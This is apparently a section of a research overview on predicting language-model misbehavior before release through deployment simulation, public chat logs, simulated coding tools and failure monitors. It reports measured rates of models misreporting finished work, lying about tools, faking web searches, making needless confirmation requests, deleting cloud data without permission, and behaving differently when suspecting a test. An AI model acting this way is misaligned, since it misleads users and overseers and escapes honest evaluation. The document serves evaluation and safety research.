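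Conditions can change when the developer replaces the model or the software around it changes. The main evidence, from OpenAI, is about new models in a familiar product.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a way to estimate how often a model will misbehave once people use it. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

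1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each conversation off right after the chosen message and discard the rest.
3. Let the new model answer that message.
4. Have another model check the answers for known kinds of misbehavior, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The share of answers it flags is the forecast. A separate audit looks for new kinds.
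5. After release, run the same check on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, for example, by having it answer messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate after release was 207.

Models also rarely classify these conversations as tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. For ordinary benchmarks, the figure was about 99% or higher.

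The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 misbehaviors: 11 involve disallowed content, and most of the others involve some form of dishonesty. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests sent through the API or the coding agent Codex. The models could use some tools, such as a browser, but the conversations were mostly chat.

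### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates of 20 misbehaviors in each of three releases. Across these 60 forecasts, the correlation between the two rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a rare behavior as for a common one. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

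The simulation also predicted the direction of most large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The same kind of content can count as several cases, once for each release. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had provoked misbehavior before, got 7 right. Across all 20 misbehaviors, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

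The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some misbehaviors are common in every model and others are always rare, so the old rates alone allow a good guess. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

Williams and colleagues preregistered a formal test of this comparison. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but finalized the forecasts before anyone looked at the outcomes. The test scores each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of incidents. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 misbehaviors but not on average (p = 0.66), so the results don't show that it beats the old rates.

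That average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviors. The simulation badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would present made-up facts as true, and it would have had the better average if this category were excluded. It did well at predicting lies about tools, and excluding that category would have left it much further behind.

### Why the old rate is hard to beat

The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

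| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Harassment hardly changed between the two models, so the old model's rate in the real product was a nearly correct prediction for the new one. The simulation added an error that this rate did not have. Lying about tools tripled, which the old rate could not have shown. The simulation did show it because it used the new model.

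The same pattern holds more widely. The simulation was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 misbehaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This split somewhat favors the simulation, because the old rate is by definition off by at least 1.5 times in the group with larger changes. A developer also doesn't know before release which group a misbehavior will fall into.

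When a company tracks its agent's success rate, last month's rate is a good forecast for this month as long as its suppliers don't change their APIs. But the company can't tell from past rates when a supplier will make a change.

### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

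People may have sent GPT-5.4 different messages from the ones they sent GPT-5.2, or the simulated environment may have differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages that people had actually sent to GPT-5.4. The ratio between the actual rate and the forecast then splits into two factors:

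$$\frac{r_{\text{actual}}}{r_{5.4\to 5.2}}=\underbrace{\frac{r_{\text{actual}}}{r_{5.4\to 5.4}}}_{\text{environment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r_{5.4\to 5.4}}{r_{5.4\to 5.2}}}_{\text{conversations}}$$

Here r with the subscript 5.4→5.2 is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, and r with the subscript 5.4→5.4 is the rate when it answers its own. The environment factor compares the same model's rates inside and outside the simulation on the same kind of conversations. The conversations factor compares rates on older and newer conversations inside the simulation. The factors can cancel out, so the forecast looks perfect if the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

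The largest errors came mainly from imperfect copies of the real environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The use of older conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold calculator-hacking error, which leaves a factor of at least about 8 (21 / 2.5) for the environment.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated its answers through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. If they are right, this is unplanned evidence about transfer. The same model, answering the same kind of messages, showed a bad habit at least eight times less often because of differences in the surrounding software that were not meant to affect its behavior.

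That was the most extreme of the 20 cases. OpenAI later repeated the check with an improved simulation and reported the results in the GPT-5.6 system card. When GPT-5.5 answered its own conversations in the simulation, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misbehaviors such as deception, with both errors partly due to chance. OpenAI could not determine how accurate the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 had been, because the simulation had changed too much since then.

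The age of the log still matters. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between models. OpenAI also adjusted ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' requests may not be the only cause. The researchers suggest sampling from the most recent weeks.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Copying the environment is much harder for agents than for chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model repeat those calls on live systems, because the model might cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

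Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, with a newer model redoing the last turn of each. A judge model then saw the real and simulated last turns in random order and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time.

At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator four aids:

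- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical reply
- a copy of the codebase as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of tool calls and replies from other runs
- read-only access to online services

With all four, the judge picked the simulated turn 49.5% of the time.

This shows only that the replies looked real to one judge, but there is also some evidence that the forecasts were accurate. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs, its misbehavior rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation forecast more actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, the judge picked the simulated turn 42% of the time.

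OpenAI (2026) used the method again for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged such serious actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of its simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several other models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast is too favorable. However, the gap between the two models did not shrink when OpenAI excluded runs in which either model showed such signs.

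The aids work best when the tools haven't changed. If a supplier introduces a new tool, the original run contains no calls to it that could be copied, and the database contains no earlier replies from it. A simulator could invent replies from the documentation, but these would probably leave out the silent failures that hurt agents most.

### Forecasts from public chat logs

Outsiders can't use ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Since the chats are two to three years old, WildChat also shows how well a log predicts behavior after people's use of AI has changed.

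Williams and colleagues tried forecasting how often models would misbehave in deployment from WildChat, an older log from different users. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer messages from 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

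*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a separate analysis of five models and 19 misbehaviors, so its figures differ from the paper's. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviors most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work, than for the other 13.

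The figure of 37 is hard to interpret because the average error across all eight non-content misbehaviors, which include these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The two figures must use different measures. The agent-related forecasts were significantly worse in a separate statistical test, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

The likely reason is that WildChat contains little of the kind of work agents do, and a model has no opportunity to lie about a tool's reply when the conversation doesn't call for a tool. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

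However, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was about as common on WildChat as in real use, presumably because people were also asking for calculations in 2023. An old log can reveal a new behavior if it contains the situations that trigger it.

### A new model in the same product

All these forecasts concern misbehavior rather than success, so an agent that failed every task but honestly reported each failure would have a perfect record. The misbehavior is also rare. Even after its large increase, calculator hacking affected only 0.035% of answers, whereas changed tools often lower agents' success rates by tens of percentage points. We therefore can't infer from the OpenAI results how well a log would forecast a drop in success.

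The simulation also regenerates only one answer or turn, so it can't show how an early mistake affects the rest of a run. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but an agent's mistakes have more chances to build up than a chatbot's.

Most importantly, OpenAI changed the model within much the same product, while a buyer often moves the same model to different software. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do, and they say new third-party tools could make old conversations unrepresentative. For instance, a log of successful work on Linux would not have shown how badly the same models do on iPhones.

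A buyer could adapt the method by replaying its own logged tasks with the same model and the changed tool, though the researchers did not try this. It would require a working copy of the changed tool, and the result would be a before-and-after test on realistic tasks, not a forecast from the log alone.

### Tasks that never reach the log

Logs also leave out tasks that users chose not to delegate. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a GPT-5 agent that operated Windows programs for them. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, and the agent completed 52.5% of them.

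In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had avoided sensitive tasks, such as banking or anything involving passwords. Some also stopped giving the agent types of task it had repeatedly failed, even in other programs. For example, after it struggled with advanced formatting in Word, they didn't ask it to do similar work in OneNote. The researchers therefore say that the success rate applies only to tasks that participants chose to attempt.

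An agent can seem to improve when users simply give it fewer of the tasks it often fails. Suppose an agent completes 90% of simple formatting tasks and 20% of advanced ones. In the first month, a user gives it 50 of each, and it completes 55 out of 100. In the second month, the user gives it 50 simple tasks but only 5 advanced ones, and it completes 46 out of 55, or 84%. A company that bases its forecast on the second month will overestimate how well the agent will do when a new department starts sending it advanced tasks.

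Replaying the log with other models doesn't remove the problem. Kodandaram and colleagues ran the same commands with four more models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5% of them. But participants had chosen those commands while working with GPT-5. If they stopped asking for things it did badly, the log underrepresents GPT-5's weaknesses more than the other models', and the comparison may exaggerate its lead.

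The log still helped explain failures. In 17% of the commands that GPT-5 didn't complete, it followed a familiar procedure instead of responding to what was on the screen. Some commands that worked in Word failed in OneNote because the agent looked for controls where Word has them. Those runs gave good reason to expect trouble in other programs that resemble Word, which the overall success rate would not have shown.

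### Predicting which runs will fail

Logs might also help while an agent is working. A developer can train a monitor on recorded runs to warn when the current run is likely to fail, so that the run can be stopped or a person called. If the monitor detected general signs of failure, it could be especially valuable in unfamiliar software.

Published monitors often look accurate by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, perfect prediction gives 1, and the values reported for recent monitors range from 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that much of this accuracy may come from recognizing hard tasks rather than identifying which runs will fail.

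They illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. Imagine a monitor that never looks at the runs and gives every run its task's overall failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half. In the remaining pair, the monitor is wrong. Its AUROC is therefore

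$$\frac{81+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 18}{100}=0.90$$

Yet it can't tell which attempt at a given task will fail.

The problem gets worse with more tasks, because almost every pair then consists of runs from different tasks. In a set of 80,036 coding runs by three models, only 0.025% of the pairs were runs of the same task by the same model. A score based only on past failure rates reached an AUROC of 0.945 on this set, but exactly 0.5 within a task. A monitor that perfectly distinguished failed from successful attempts at the same task would have raised the overall AUROC by only about 0.0001.

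Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then compared only runs of the same task by the same model. Early in a run, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing. The researchers replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget to find out how high a monitor would need to score for stopping runs early to be worthwhile. Stopping early saves tokens but also ends some runs that would have succeeded. In the main replay, it helped only when the monitor scored at least 0.84 with a larger budget, or 0.93 with a smaller one.

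The signs of failure do become clearer as a run goes on. On the 80,036 coding runs, the score within a task rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. The signs are also clearer in weaker models. Among 17 models on another set of tasks, the monitor scored 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. A company that upgrades to a better model may therefore have fewer failures but find them harder to spot. However, the models also differ in other ways, so strength may not be the cause.

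Knowing which tasks are hard is useful in itself. When two models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times, their success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.86. Using one model's record to choose which tasks the other should attempt first raised the number solved within a small budget from 53 to 162, though the calculation assumed that the developer knew in advance how many tokens each task would take.

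Here too, a log helped forecast the behavior of a different model in the same environment. In new software, an agent faces tasks that nobody has recorded. Predicting failure on new coding tasks from the task description and the name of the software project gave an AUROC of only about 0.60. The 0.945 score required results from earlier attempts at the same tasks, which a buyer can get only by running the agent in the new software.
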